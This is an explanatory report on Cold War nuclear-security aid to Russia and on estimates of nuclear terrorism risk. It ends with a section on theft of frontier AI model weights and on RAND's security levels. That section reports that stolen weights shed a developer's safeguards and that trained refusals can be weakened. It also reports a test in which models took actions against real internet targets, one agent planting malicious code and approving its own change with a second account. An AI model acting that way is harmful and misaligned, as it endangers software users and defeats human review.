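The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, made the fullest case against the programme in the mid-1990s. It argued that the aid had eased the Russian military's budget problems and so freed money for new weapons and the war in Chechnya. But aid could free money only if it covered work that Russia would otherwise have paid for. Russia had promised in the START treaty to destroy many of its missiles, so American money for that job may well have spared the Russian budget. The argument is weaker for security at nuclear sites, because Russia was often not paying for it in the early 1990s. Cato also complained that the programme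 had so far done very little, but if that was true, the programme cannot have freed much money.

### Taking the uranium away

The surest way to protect a site is to remove any material worth stealing. In 1994 a warehouse at the Ulba metal plant in Ust-Kamenogorsk, in eastern Kazakhstan, held about 600 kg of highly enriched uranium. It was submarine fuel, enriched to about 90%, and it was poorly documented and poorly secured. By the IAEA's measure, it was enough for about 21 bombs.

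Kazakhstan's government agreed to let the United States take the uranium. In a secret operation called Project Sapphire, an American team packed it at the plant and flew it out. NTI suggests that Iran might have paid a billion dollars for enough to make one bomb, though this is speculation. Project Sapphire was the clearest success of the whole effort because it removed badly guarded uranium, so nobody had to keep securing it at the plant. But it depended on a government that was willing to give the material up, and Russia was not going to give up most of its own stock.

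In February 1993 Russia agreed to dilute 500 tonnes of weapons uranium over 20 years and sell the result to the United States as fuel for power stations. Diluting, or down-blending, reverses enrichment by mixing in uranium that contains much less uranium-235. A plant can mix 1 kg of uranium at 90% uranium-235 with about 29.5 kg at 1.5% to get 30.5 kg at 4.4%, which is ordinary reactor fuel. Anyone who wanted to turn it back into bomb material would need an enrichment plant.

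The last shipment left Russia in 2013. By then the deal had removed about 18,000 significant quantities, more than 800 times as much as Project Sapphire, and for years the fuel supplied roughly a tenth of American electricity. The deal was a commercial contract, separate from the Nunn-Lugar grants. It brought money into the Russian nuclear industry when the industry badly needed it, and gave both sides a reason to continue when they were quarrelling about other things.

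The purchase did less to prevent theft than its size suggests, because Russia still has far more HEU than a thief would need. Removing 500 tonnes helped only if some of it had been kept where someone could have stolen it. Diluting the uranium also meant moving it between plants and processing it, which gave insiders the kind of opportunity Smirnov had used at Podolsk.

### Fences, sensors and accounts

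The rest of the material had to be protected where it was. The Pentagon took on the warhead stores, and the Energy Department most of the sites with loose uranium and plutonium. Russian secrecy hindered both departments.

The Pentagon bought 123 km of fencing for warhead stores. Russia's defence ministry said it would put up the fences itself but made little progress. The Pentagon also bought and tested alarms and other equipment that it could not install, because the ministry would not let Americans inside any of the stores or even say exactly how many needed work. The two governments agreed on limited access only in February 2003, more than 11 years after Congress passed the law. Two years later, at a summit in Bratislava, presidents George W. Bush and Vladimir Putin promised to speed up the work. The American departments reported that they had finished the warhead sites by the end of 2008.

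At the material sites, the Energy Department worked on physical protection, control and material accounting. Physical protection keeps intruders out with fences, locks and alarms. Control limits who can reach the material and checks what they carry out, for instance with radiation detectors at the exits. Insiders committed most of the known thefts, so control and accounting mattered at least as much as physical protection. But a 1999 report by the US National Research Council, which Talmadge cites, found considerable progress on physical protection and little on the primitive accounting systems at almost all sites.

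### Why the scientists moved faster

Diplomats and scientists separately started the Energy Department's work. Talmadge compared the two efforts using documents and interviews with participants from both.

The diplomats began in early 1992 with about $10 million, or 2.5% of the first Nunn-Lugar budget. Committees in Washington wrote the American position and the State Department delivered it, so the two sides had a serious exchange only about once every few months. Any change to the position felt like a concession. The Russian negotiators suspected American motives and did not want to admit officially that they had trouble controlling their material.

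The United States and Russia took nearly two years to agree to improve security on one production line at a civilian fuel plant in Elektrostal. The line handled only low-enriched uranium, and the agreement did not cover the thousands of kilograms of highly enriched uranium at the same site. A theft in which an Elektrostal worker was a suspect took place eight months later.

American and Soviet weapons scientists had got to know each other through joint arms-control experiments in the late 1980s. In December 1991 Siegfried Hecker, who then ran Los Alamos, proposed working with the Russian laboratories, but for two years the Energy Department let the laboratories collaborate only on pure science. In April 1994 a new under-secretary, Charles Curtis, told Hecker to go ahead with nuclear security and promised to find the money. The Russian scientists got approval from Moscow over a weekend. Within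 six weeks Hecker signed six contracts at Arzamas-16, the Russian counterpart of Los Alamos.

They also started work on Building 116 at the Kurchatov Institute in Moscow, where for several years only a decrepit chain-link fence and an unarmed night watchman had protected the highly enriched uranium. By the end of 1994 the scientists had largely finished a new security system there, and all their work so far had cost less than $2 million. Russia's atomic energy minister, Viktor Mikhailov, had the demonstration equipment moved to his office and showed it to hundreds of officials.

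Talmadge's lists of sites show how different the two tracks were. She rates each site by the type and amount of material it held:

| | Scientists' track, 1994–96 | Governments' track, 1994–97 |
|---|---|---|
| Sites where work began | 9 | 17 |
| High significance | 5 | 1 |
| Moderate significance | 4 | 7 |
| Low significance | 0 | 9 |

The scientists gained access to more important sites partly because they could adapt the plan to each building and agreed on the details before either government took a position. Hecker described the arrangement as "you work your government, we'll work our government." By the time officials saw a proposal, people on both sides had committed to it, which made it awkward to refuse. The Russians also brought their security service, the FSB, into the early discussions, so it had less reason to block the result.

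The two sides also found a way around the ban on foreigners in the most secret buildings. Russian staff installed the equipment themselves and sent back photographs, videotapes and signed certificates as proof, which the two sides called "assurances." They used assurances at the two main weapons laboratories, Arzamas-16 and Chelyabinsk-70. By early 1998 both governments had agreed in writing to extend them to the four plants where Russia assembled and dismantled its warheads.

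That extension never happened. In 1997 several of the scientists' supporters left the American government, and a group of mid-level Energy Department officials merged the two tracks and took charge. They had reasonable arguments. The budget had grown from about $40 million in 1995 to almost $115 million in 1997, and the department was legally responsible for it. Nobody had ranked the sites by risk, some projects had little to do with security, and some American scientists seemed keen to promote their own laboratories' products. A single bad audit could have led Congress to stop supporting the programme.

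The new managers wrote standard rules without asking the Russians and applied them to projects already under way. In 1999 they refused to sign new contracts at the six most sensitive sites unless Americans could go inside. Russian law made that impossible, and the FSB, which Putin had taken over in 1998, was already telling Russians that the cooperation was a cover for spying. Work that was about to start at the warhead plants, which held thousands of kilograms of weapons material, did not go ahead.

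The Russian navy's programme is the best evidence for Talmadge's explanation. A small, stable team of American and Russian specialists ran it separately, with less than a tenth of the money spent on material security between 1996 and 1999. By January 2001 work had begun at every naval fuel site, and Americans could enter all the buildings there, while they were shut out of 73% of the buildings at the weapons laboratories. Both programmes dealt with the same Russian government, so worsening relations between the two countries cannot explain the whole difference.

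Favourable circumstances may still explain some of the naval programme's success. The navy had unusual independence, a strong backer in the defence ministry, and had itself suffered thefts. In Washington, a powerful senator protected the laboratory that led the work. Talmadge discounts the thefts as an explanation because other institutions had also lost material without becoming as cooperative, but she admits that there is little public information about the naval programme. Her evidence also depends partly on participants' memories, and the scientists among them had an obvious interest in saying that scientists did better.

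Governments also moved quickly in the later work on warhead stores, once two presidents wanted them to. This fits Talmadge's conclusion that leaders should provide money and political cover, and let technical experts work out what to do at each site.

### Paying the scientists

Guards and fences could not stop experts from taking their knowledge abroad. *Politics, bureaucracy, and the proliferation of nuclear knowledge* (Weiner, 2011) reports that by 1996 staff at one of Russia's main weapons laboratories had gone five months without pay, and that the average wage there was about $30 a month. Stories circulated that Soviet experts were helping Iran, Iraq and North Korea.

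In late 1992 the United States, Japan, the European Union and Russia set up the International Science and Technology Center in Moscow. A similar centre in Kyiv followed a year later. Both centres paid teams that included weapons scientists to do civilian research. By early 2010 the Moscow centre had awarded $836.5 million to more than 70,000 scientists. That averages only about $12,000 each over 16 years, before subtracting equipment and overheads. Most spent fewer than 50 days a year on the projects, but a few weeks of Western pay could make a large difference to someone earning $30 a month.

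Congress's auditors found in 1995 that some of the scientists receiving grants were probably still working on weapons the rest of the time. Critics concluded that the United States was subsidising Russian weapons research. The State Department replied that the grants were only meant to supplement the scientists' income, and it later tightened its checks on how they used the money. The critics had a point if the aim was to shrink Russia's weapons laboratories, but a steady job at one of them was not a problem if the aim was to stop scientists selling their knowledge abroad.

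The United States spent more than $1.2 billion on programmes for weapons scientists up to 2008. Weiner studied four of them and found that they kept some scientists and institutes going through the worst years but created few permanent civilian jobs. She blames the American departments for this more than Russia, because each department defined the task and measured success in ways that suited itself.

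### Would they have gone?

Deborah Ball, of the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, and the sociologist Theodore Gerber tried to find out whether the grants worked. *Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (2005) reports their main results. Between November 2002 and January 2003, a Russian polling firm interviewed 602 physicists, chemists and biologists at 20 institutes and asked them, among other things, whether they would consider working in North Korea, Iran, Syria or Iraq.

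About a fifth said they would. According to the Wilson Center's *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, a summary of Ball's 2004 lecture, 12% of those who had received a Western grant were willing to go, compared with 25% of those who had applied without success or never applied. Older scientists and women were less willing. Experience of weapons research made no difference.

Success itself might explain the gap, since successful scientists get grants and also have less reason to leave. Ball and Gerber have a partial answer. If success were the only cause, scientists with Russian grants should have been just as reluctant to leave, but *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, a conference paper on the survey, reports that Russian grants made no difference. But scientists who sought out Western partners may already have been less interested in working for Iran or North Korea, and a survey taken at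 one moment cannot rule this out.

The answers may also be too favourable to the grants. *Scientists in a Changed Institutional Environment* (Gerber and Ball, 2008) reports that interviewers told respondents the study was meant to evaluate Western aid. The State Department, which helped to fund the aid, also paid for the survey. Respondents who hoped for another grant had good reason not to say they might move to North Korea.

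A larger gap in the sample is that it left out the people who designed and built nuclear weapons, because the atomic energy ministry would not let the interviewers into its institutes. The first survey took place entirely at open institutes that did both civilian and military research. A second round in 2004 reached 600 scientists at closed biological institutes, but only on condition that the institutes' own employees asked the questions. The first survey also had to replace 130 of the scientists it had chosen because they were working abroad or somewhere else far away, so any who had gone to one of the four countries would not have appeared in the results.

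The survey is therefore fairly good evidence that Western grants were associated with more caution about such jobs, but weak evidence about how many nuclear experts would have left. Even a few could matter a great deal. The National Academies point out that one or two spies like Klaus Fuchs could do serious damage, and the Moscow centre could not stop determined espionage. Scientists could also pass on knowledge without emigrating. Parrish and Robinson (2000) describe a growing problem of foreigners coming to former Soviet institutes for training. In July 1998 Russia closed a course for Iranian students at a technical university in St Petersburg on national security grounds.

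### The programme's share of the credit

Nunn and Lugar wrote in the foreword to Harahan's history that it is "impossible to determine what tragedies may have been avoided." But some results are easy to attribute to the programme. Without it, the uranium in Kazakhstan would probably have stayed in its warehouse longer, and Building 116 would have kept its old fence. Many of the missiles would also have lasted longer, although some would have been scrapped anyway because of treaties or age.

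The programme alone can hardly have caused the drop in known smuggling after mid-1995. By then, work had started at only a handful of sites and was far from complete at most of them. It did not reach Smirnov's old institute in Podolsk until 1996, four years after his thefts. The programme may still have helped to keep thefts down later.

Russia's recovery removed much of the original motive for theft. The economy started growing again in 1999, wages arrived on time, and the state regained control over its nuclear sites. Gerber and Ball mention that government spending on science also rose in those years. The stronger FSB that obstructed the Americans may also have deterred some thieves. The recovery came too late to explain what happened in the mid-1990s, when many workers were still waiting for their pay.

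The case for the programme is strongest for the years from about 1994 to 1999, when Russia could not or would not pay for its own nuclear security. American money still bought better equipment after that, but Russia could increasingly have paid for it itself. It might not have done so, because its officials had often denied that there was a problem.

### Russia ends the cooperation

As Russia grew richer, it became less willing to accept help. In August 2010 President Dmitri Medvedev announced that Russia would leave the Moscow science centre, which had by then given out more than $850 million, according to WMD Junction's *The Dying Voice of Cooperative Nonproliferation's Greatest Advocates*. In October 2012 Russia said it would not renew the umbrella agreement with the United States, and the agreement expired in June 2013. A narrower agreement allowed some work on material security to continue,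 but in December 2014, nine months after annexing Crimea, Russia told the United States it would accept no more help at most of its sites.

By then the American programme had largely moved elsewhere. The Pentagon requested $519 million for 2013. Of that, $276 million was for work on dangerous diseases, which it was extending to Africa, and only about $100 million was for nuclear security worldwide.

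The Americans left behind a lot of equipment that needed maintenance. Sensors fail, software goes out of date and new guards need training. The Pentagon had already moved from installing equipment at warhead stores to helping maintain it, and its budget request for those stores fell from $87 million for 2007 to under $10 million for 2011. Russia is now responsible for the maintenance and training, and can afford both. But American specialists can no longer visit the sites to see whether the alarms work or whether anyone checks the records of nuclear material.

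Little of the cooperation remained by 2025, when Russia also left the plutonium disposal agreement. The Pentagon's threat-reduction programme continues in other countries on a smaller budget, about $350 million for 2025 and about $280 million for 2026. Stricker (2026), in *Washington Reportedly Limits Funding to Key WMD Verification Agencies*, describes limits on American funding for two leading international non-proliferation agencies, though the State Department says their work advances US national security. The US was nonetheless spending more on defence overall. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Defense Spending Rises by More Than 17 Percent* (2026) reported the increase in March, seven months earlier.

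## How likely nuclear terrorism has been judged to be

No terrorist group has ever set off a nuclear explosion, so nobody can calculate the chance of one from past cases. People have estimated it anyway, partly to argue about how much programmes like Nunn-Lugar were worth. Their figures range from nearly 90% per decade to less than one in a million per attempt. All are for a nuclear explosion, not a "dirty bomb", which scatters radioactive material with ordinary explosives.

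### Allison's bet

Graham Allison, a political scientist at Harvard, made the best-known forecast. In *How to Stop Nuclear Terror*, Allison (2004) wrote that a nuclear terrorist attack on the United States would be more likely than not within a decade unless Washington changed course. He later explained in an article for Harvard's Belfer Center that the forecast assumed governments would do no more and no less than they were already doing.

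In *Nuclear Terrorism: Did We Beat the Odds or Change Them?*, Allison (2018) describes where the number came from. People who read the book before publication told him that policymakers would want to know how likely an attack was in the near future, so he gave his best judgement. He then bet several colleagues $51 against their $49 that terrorists would carry out a nuclear attack somewhere in the world by the end of 2014, and he lost the bet.

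Allison still defended the estimate, arguing that a single toss landing tails is very little evidence about whether a coin has a 51% chance of landing heads. He later forecast a 51% or higher chance of an attack by the end of 2024, and again none occurred. He admitted that the second figure came from his gut and that he might have "slipped from analysis to advocacy."

The first forecast is hard to test because it was conditional, and governments did do more after 2004. By Allison's account, they removed all weapons-usable material from over a dozen countries and shut down or converted more than 50 civilian research reactors that had run on highly enriched uranium. The second forecast was unconditional, so it was more clearly wrong.

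Allison's more lasting point is that small yearly risks add up. If the chance of an attack is 10% a year, the chance of at least one in 50 years is 99.5%. At 1% a year, it is 39.5%. When Allison called nuclear terrorism both inevitable and preventable, he meant that it was almost certain if the yearly risk stayed high, but that governments could lower that risk.

Others guessed higher and lower. Richard Garwin, one of the designers of the hydrogen bomb, put the probability at 20% a year, which comes to 89% over a decade. Arms Control Wonk (2007), a blog on nuclear policy, discussed his estimate, and the blogger thought the probability was about ten times lower because fissile material is so hard to get.

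### The Lugar survey

For *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses* (Lugar, 2005), Senator Lugar sent questionnaires to 132 security specialists whose opinions he valued, and 85 replied. Their estimates of the chance of a nuclear attack somewhere in the world within ten years averaged 29.2%, with a median of 20%. One person answered zero and four answered 100%.

The question covered attacks by governments as well as terrorists. In a separate question, 79% said that terrorists were the more likely attackers. That answer can't be used to divide the 29.2% between terrorists and governments, because someone who thought terrorists were only slightly more likely gave the same answer as someone who was sure the attackers would be terrorists.

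Booker, Baxter and Scouras (2024), in *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction*, reexamined the results and noticed that far more people gave an answer between 50% and 59% than in the ranges on either side. By their percentages, 13 of the 79 people who answered the ten-year question chose that range, while one chose between 40% and 49% and one between 60% and 69%. Most of the 13 probably wrote 50%, which people often say when they have no idea. Without them, the average would be about 25%.

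Lugar also chose the respondents, who included Allison and Sam Nunn, so the survey is not independent of Allison's forecast. The journalist Carl Bialik argued at the time that arms experts tend to overstate the risk because doing so makes their expertise more valuable. Lugar warned that the survey was not a scientific poll, but of 119 later documents that Booker and colleagues found citing it, 105 used its results either without criticism or despite doubts about them.

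### Bunn's model

Bunn (2006), in *A Mathematical Model of the Risk of Nuclear Terrorism*, broke the problem into parts that people could argue about separately. Matthew Bunn, a nuclear-security researcher at Harvard who had advised the White House, began with the number of groups that might try to get a bomb and how often they would try. Each attempt takes one of four routes:

| Route | Chance that a group chooses it | Chance that it works | Product |
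|---|---|---|---|
| Theft by outsiders | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| Theft by insiders | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.09 |
| Black market | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.06 |
| Gift or sale by a state | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

The products add up to 0.20, so a group obtains a weapon, or enough material for one, in one attempt out of five. Bunn then assumes a 40% chance that the group can turn what it has into a working bomb, and a 70% chance that it delivers and detonates the bomb. Multiplying the three probabilities gives 0.056, or about one successful attempt in 18.

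Bunn assumes two capable groups, each with a 30% chance of making an attempt in a given year, or 0.6 attempts a year on average. The chance of an attack in a year is therefore 1 − 0.944^0.6, or 3.4%. The chance of ten years without one is 0.966^10, or 71%, which leaves a 29% chance of at least one attack. Bunn says the match with Lugar's average is a coincidence.

Bunn calls his inputs "one plausible estimate" and invites readers to try their own. His rate of attempts, 30% a year for each of two groups, looks high. He counts three to six known attempts in the previous 15 years, which works out to 10–20% a year for each group. He chose 30% in case some attempts had gone undetected. Using 10–20% instead lowers the estimated chance of nuclear terrorism over a decade to between 11% and 21%. Keeping the rate at 30% but halving both the chance that each route works and the chance of building the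 bomb lowers it to 8%.

The model is more useful for comparing policies than for its 29% estimate. If better security halved the success rate of both kinds of theft and cut black-market success by 40%, and groups then made 20% fewer attempts, the risk over a decade would drop from 29% to 14%. Bunn also tries a counterterrorism policy that removes a fifth of the groups and cuts the remaining groups' chance of success by 40%. He reports that this lowers the risk to 9.4%, but he seems to have applied the 40% cut to the yearly risk instead of the risk per attempt. His inputs give about 15%, so the two policies reduce the risk by about the same amount.

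Bunn's model also assumes that a few groups make a few attempts and look for the weakest target, whereas in some earlier models the risk grew with the number of sites or tonnes. Under Bunn's assumption, a site with material for a thousand bombs is hardly more dangerous than an equally guarded site with material for ten. If that's right, securing the worst-guarded sites matters much more than shrinking the total stockpile. This supports the work on Building 116 in Moscow more than diluting 500 tonnes of Russian uranium.

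Even a small probability could justify a lot of spending. Bunn puts the cost of an attack at $4 trillion, so a 1% chance per decade amounts to an expected loss of $4 billion a year. The American threat-reduction programmes cost about $1 billion a year at their height. By this reckoning, they would have been worth the money if they cut that risk by a quarter. But the $4 trillion is a guess too, and it includes effects on the world economy that nobody can measure in advance.

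### Mueller's twenty hurdles

John Mueller, a political scientist at Ohio State University, thinks almost everyone has exaggerated the danger. In *Atomic Obsession* (2010), he recalls that in 1960 a distinguished commentator called it a "certainty" that several nuclear weapons would go off within ten years. He doubts that any terrorist group really wants the bomb, and says one that tried to get it would have a "vanishingly small" chance of success.

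Mueller (2008) mainly argues in *The Atomic Terrorist* that a terrorist group would have to clear a long series of obstacles, including getting the uranium, recruiting specialists and keeping the project secret for a long time. He counts twenty obstacles, and failing at any one ends the attempt. Kwok, in a University of Ottawa paper, traces the idea to another analyst, Michael Levi.

If a group has a one in two chance at each hurdle, its chance of clearing all twenty in a single attempt is 1 in 2^20, or about one in a million. If its chance at each hurdle is one in three, that falls to 1 in 3^20, or about one in 3.5 billion. At Bunn's rate of six attempts a decade, the one in a million chance becomes roughly one in 175,000 per decade.

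Multiplying like this is only correct if the hurdles are independent, meaning that clearing one makes a group no more likely to clear the next. They almost certainly aren't, because a group with money, a safe place to work and a good organiser has an advantage at nearly every step. Suppose that 99 groups in 100 have a 50% chance at each hurdle, and the hundredth has a 90% chance. The average chance at a single hurdle rises only from 50% to 50.4%. But the hundredth group has a 12% chance of clearing all twenty, so the chance for a group picked at random is about one in 800, which is more than a thousand times higher than Mueller's figure.

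The number of hurdles also depends partly on how the analyst divides the task. If a hurdle with a one in two chance of success is split into two, each with a one in two chance, the final estimate halves although the task is no harder. A group that fails at one hurdle can sometimes try again or take another route.

Mueller is still right that a plan with many necessary steps is less likely to work than it sounds. Bunn's single figure of 40% for building a bomb covers a great deal of work. To have Bunn's 5.6% chance of success per attempt, a group facing twenty equal hurdles would need an 87% chance of clearing each one. That seems optimistic for a secret project by people who have never done it before, but Mueller's one in two seems arbitrary, and neither man has data that would settle the question.

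### What twenty quiet years show

More than twenty years have passed since Allison's forecast and the Lugar survey, and twenty since Bunn's article. The table shows how likely twenty years without an attack would be if each estimate were right and the risk stayed constant.

| Estimate | Chance of an attack in ten years | Chance of twenty quiet years |
|---|---|---|
| Garwin, 20% a year | 89% | 1% |
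| Allison, more likely than not | over 50% | under 25% |
| Lugar, average answer (any nuclear attack) | 29% | 50% |
| Lugar, median answer (any nuclear attack) | 20% | 64% |
| Bunn, main example | 29% | 50% |
| Bunn, chances of success halved | 8% | 84% |
| Mueller, one in two at each hurdle, six attempts a decade | 0.0006% | over 99.99% |

The absence of a nuclear terrorist attack is strong evidence against Garwin's figure, moderate evidence against Allison's, and only weak evidence against Bunn's. Someone who in 2006 thought Bunn's 3.4% a year and a risk of practically zero were equally likely to be right should now give Bunn's figure a one in three chance, because twenty years without an attack are twice as likely if the risk is practically zero. The absence of an attack barely helps distinguish Bunn's lower figure from Mueller's.

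Booker and colleagues tried a similar calculation on the Lugar survey. They treated the spread of answers as a starting estimate and updated it for the years without an attack, which lowered the average only from 29.2% to 23.2%. They present this as an illustration because they don't trust the survey enough to base conclusions on it.

Lugar's survey also covered biological, chemical and radiological attacks, and he reported that the combined risk of some such attack, including a nuclear one, was as high as 70% over ten years. None of the attacks he described took place. That outcome had a 30% chance even if the experts were right, so it suggests that they overestimated the danger but does not prove it.

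The risk has probably also changed over time. Allison credits the campaign against al-Qaeda and the removal of vulnerable material with lowering it. If he is right, a high estimate for 2004 is consistent with two decades without a nuclear terrorist attack, and the risk will stay low only if the precautions continue.

### What terrorist groups have tried

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, had money and trained scientists. In the early 1990s it looked for nuclear weapons and expertise in Russia, and bought a sheep station in Western Australia where it hoped to find uranium. It did not get a weapon or fissile material, and relied on chemical weapons instead. In March 1995 its members released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing more than a dozen people.

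Aum was looking for a seller in the same years that Smirnov and the Murmansk thieves were looking for buyers. This fits Bunn's view that the black market's main weakness is that buyers and sellers have difficulty connecting, since each must worry that the other is a swindler or a policeman.

Al-Qaeda also tried to buy uranium on the black market in Sudan in the early 1990s, but the sellers were probably frauds. In August 2001 Osama bin Laden discussed nuclear weapons in Afghanistan with two retired Pakistani nuclear scientists, Sultan Bashiruddin Mahmood and Abdul Majeed. Neither was known as a weapon designer. Pakistan detained both men that autumn, after the 11 September attacks, and the American invasion drove al-Qaeda from its bases. There is no public evidence that al-Qaeda ever had enough material for a bomb.

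Al-Qaeda remained interested for a time. *The Seven Myths of Nuclear Terrorism* (Bunn and Wier, 2005) reports that in early 2003 bin Laden obtained a religious ruling from a Saudi cleric that permitted using a nuclear bomb against American civilians if nothing else would stop American attacks on Muslims. It also describes a Russian businessman who offered $750,000 for stolen plutonium and contacted residents of Sarov, the closed city formerly known as Arzamas-16. Bunn thinks the offer may have been linked to terrorists, but this is unproven.

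The evidence about Islamic State is thinner. The group held a large area of Iraq and Syria from 2014, which gave it a safe place to work and more resources than most terrorist groups have. Allison notes that police found people involved in the 2015 attacks with surveillance footage relating to a Belgian nuclear research centre. The footage suggests an interest in the site, but not necessarily in stealing material from it. The group has since lost its territory.

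As of 2006, no terrorist attack on a nuclear site had been confirmed as an attempt to steal a weapon or nuclear material. Bunn mentions terrorist teams scouting Russian warhead stores in 2001 and an attack on an American nuclear weapons base in Germany in 1977. In one account, the 1977 attack was an attempted theft, but the base's commander believed that real thieves would have brought a larger force. Bunn finds the lack of confirmed attempts puzzling, because some research reactors with highly enriched uranium had little more than a night watchman and a chain-link fence for security.

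None of these groups got past the stage of acquiring material, so their history is weak evidence about whether terrorists could build a bomb once they had it. A 1977 study for the US Congress concluded that a small group without access to secret information could potentially build one. The difficulties Iraq and Libya had suggest that this would be harder than it sounds, but those states were trying to produce their own material, and a crude device is a smaller project than an arsenal.

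Allison thinks organisation has been the terrorists' main weakness. He attributes much of the planning of the September 2001 attacks to one man, Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, and al-Qaeda's later advances in conventional bombs to another, Ibrahim al-Asiri. This helps explain why most groups fail, as Mueller expects, but it also means that one or two unusually able people could improve a group's chances at many hurdles at once.

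### Whether a state would arm terrorists

About three-quarters of respondents to Lugar's survey chose the black market as the most likely source of a terrorist's nuclear weapon, alone or with another answer. Fewer than one in ten chose a state alone, although President George W. Bush had argued after 2001 that hostile states were the most likely source.

The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press made the fullest case against Bush's view in *Why States Won't Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists* (2013). A state might arm terrorists if it expected to stay anonymous and escape retaliation, so Lieber and Press examined a decade of terrorist attacks to see how often investigators identified the group responsible. Investigators did so for about three-quarters of attacks that killed 100 people or more, and for 36 of the 37 attacks that killed at least ten people in the United States or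 a major allied country.

Identifying the group's sponsor should not be hard either. Few states sponsor terrorism, most sponsored groups have only one or two backers, and very few of those backers have nuclear weapons or enough material to make one. Investigators might also be able to trace the material itself, but the argument does not depend on it. None of the attacks in the data was nuclear, so the 36 out of 37 may not carry over exactly. Still, a government considering arming terrorists would have to risk its survival on not being identified.

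A government that expects to fall has less to lose by sponsoring an attack. Bunn reports that before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American intelligence agencies thought Saddam Hussein was unlikely to sponsor an unconventional attack on the United States unless war was about to destroy his regime or he wanted revenge for it. Threatening to destroy a nuclear-armed government could therefore lead it to sponsor the kind of attack the threat is meant to prevent.

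The more important limit is that a weapon or material can be stolen without any government agreeing to supply it. Litwak points out in *Deterring Nuclear Terrorism* that a state would always be the source, but it might not know. Fear of being traced may persuade governments to guard their stocks better, but they can't stop a theft they haven't noticed, and most of the known thefts went unnoticed at first.

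In Bunn's model, deliberate transfers by states account for only 0.01 of the 0.20 chance of getting a weapon or material. If deterrence prevented all such transfers, the risk over ten years would fall from 29% to 28%. Someone who shares Bush's view would use different numbers and get a larger effect.

Deterrence also works less well against the terrorists themselves. The National Academies warn that some groups want retaliation, naming Islamic State, which hoped for an apocalyptic war, and American "accelerationists", extremists who use violence to bring about the collapse of society.

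### Assessments since 2024

The National Academies' committee spent 18 months on its 2024 study and saw classified evidence. It did not foresee an imminent attack with a nuclear weapon or an improvised nuclear device, but it thought the number of groups interested in nuclear or radiological weapons was probably growing. According to the report's preface, the risk of a terrorist nuclear attack on American soil "has not diminished." The committee did not put a figure on that risk.

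Its main concern was that the precautions were weakening. American defence and intelligence agencies were shifting their attention from terrorism to China and Russia, and no single agency was in charge of preventing nuclear terrorism. The international nuclear security summits had ended in 2016. Nuclear power was also spreading to countries with little experience of protecting nuclear material. These are good reasons to expect the risk to rise, but they don't show how large it was to begin with.

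Specialists still disagree about how much separate attention nuclear terrorism deserves. In *The Nuclear Terrorism Threat* (Jenkins and Lauder), Brian Jenkins of RAND, an American research organisation, argues that the threat is overblown. He thinks keeping the bomb from new states and guarding existing stocks would deal with most of the threat anyway. John Lauder, a former intelligence official, takes the opposing view in the same paper.

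Developments in 2025 and 2026 have mostly made the supply of material look less secure. Inspectors have lost track of Iran's highly enriched uranium, and the United States and Russia have both abandoned plans to dispose of surplus plutonium. In Bunn's model, these changes would raise the chance that a theft or purchase succeeds, but would not change the number of capable groups, which may well be lower now than when he wrote.

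The National Academies expect AI to help both those trying to prevent nuclear terrorism and those attempting it. In their executive summary, they suggest using AI with advanced scanners to detect radioactive material in transit. They also warn that AI-enhanced disinformation would make it harder for officials to tell people what to do after an attack. A capable AI model could also make the technical information already online easier to find and understand.

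Bunn's model gives a rough idea of how much that last change could matter. If AI doubled a group's chance of turning material into a working bomb, from 40% to 80%, and nothing else changed, the risk of nuclear terrorism over ten years would rise from 29% to 51%. The 80% figure is hypothetical, not a measurement of what any AI model can do. The increase would not help a group without fissile material, and every group known to have tried to get enough has failed.

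## How frontier model weights could be stolen and how well they are guarded

Frontier developers try to stop their models from helping with weapons or cyberattacks, but many of their safeguards work only while the model runs on computers they control. Someone who stole the weights could run the model elsewhere without those safeguards. No such theft from a frontier developer is publicly known, but Anthropic says that neither it nor any other frontier developer is secure against the most capable states.

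### What a thief would gain

A developer trains its model to refuse dangerous requests and adds other safeguards, such as classifiers, which are programs that detect and block harmful requests and answers. Staff can also look for suspicious customers and close their accounts. The classifiers and the account checks stay on the developer's servers, so a thief who copies only the weights leaves them behind. The trained refusals are part of the weights, but a thief can weaken them by training the model a little further.

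Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have identical weights but different outer safeguards, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's account of Anthropic's report. Anthropic put Fable 5 on general sale with broader classifiers, but offered Mythos 5 only by invitation because tests had shown a large improvement in its ability to carry out cyberattacks. Because the weights are the same, a thief who stole Fable 5's would also have Mythos 5.

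In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, found that such models may act against real targets on the internet when they have fewer safeguards. It ran one challenge 122 times with several models, including Mythos 5 without its normal safeguards, and gave them internet access. In ten of the runs, models took a total of 19 actions against real targets, 17 of them by Mythos 5. In the most serious case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and used a second account to approve its own change.

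To use stolen weights, a thief also needs the model's architecture, which specifies how the numbers fit together. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, Nevo, Lahav and colleagues (2024) consider the architecture easier to steal than the weights, and think a thief might be able to work it out from the weights. The thief also needs compute, though far less than training required. The study cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models, and puts the cost of running a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words).

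Only someone with enough specialised chips to hold the whole model in memory can run it at that low cost. A state with its own data centres could use stolen weights immediately, while a lone hacker would have to rent the chips or sell the weights to someone with enough chips to run them.

### RAND's five security levels

Nevo and colleagues wrote their study for RAND to give developers and officials a common way to describe how well a company protects its weights. They interviewed 32 specialists from government, the security industry and AI companies. They then defined five classes of attacker by operational capacity (OC1 to OC5) and five matching security levels (SL1 to SL5). A developer at SL3, for example, should be able to stop an OC3 attacker.

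| Level | Attacker it should stop | Attacker's resources | Some of what it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person with limited skills, several days, $1,000 | Multi-factor login, restricted access |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks, $10,000 | Encrypted weights, kept only on servers |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, $1 million; or one insider | Software that lets staff use the weights without copying them |
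| SL4 | Standard operations by leading states | 100 people, a year, $10 million | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data |
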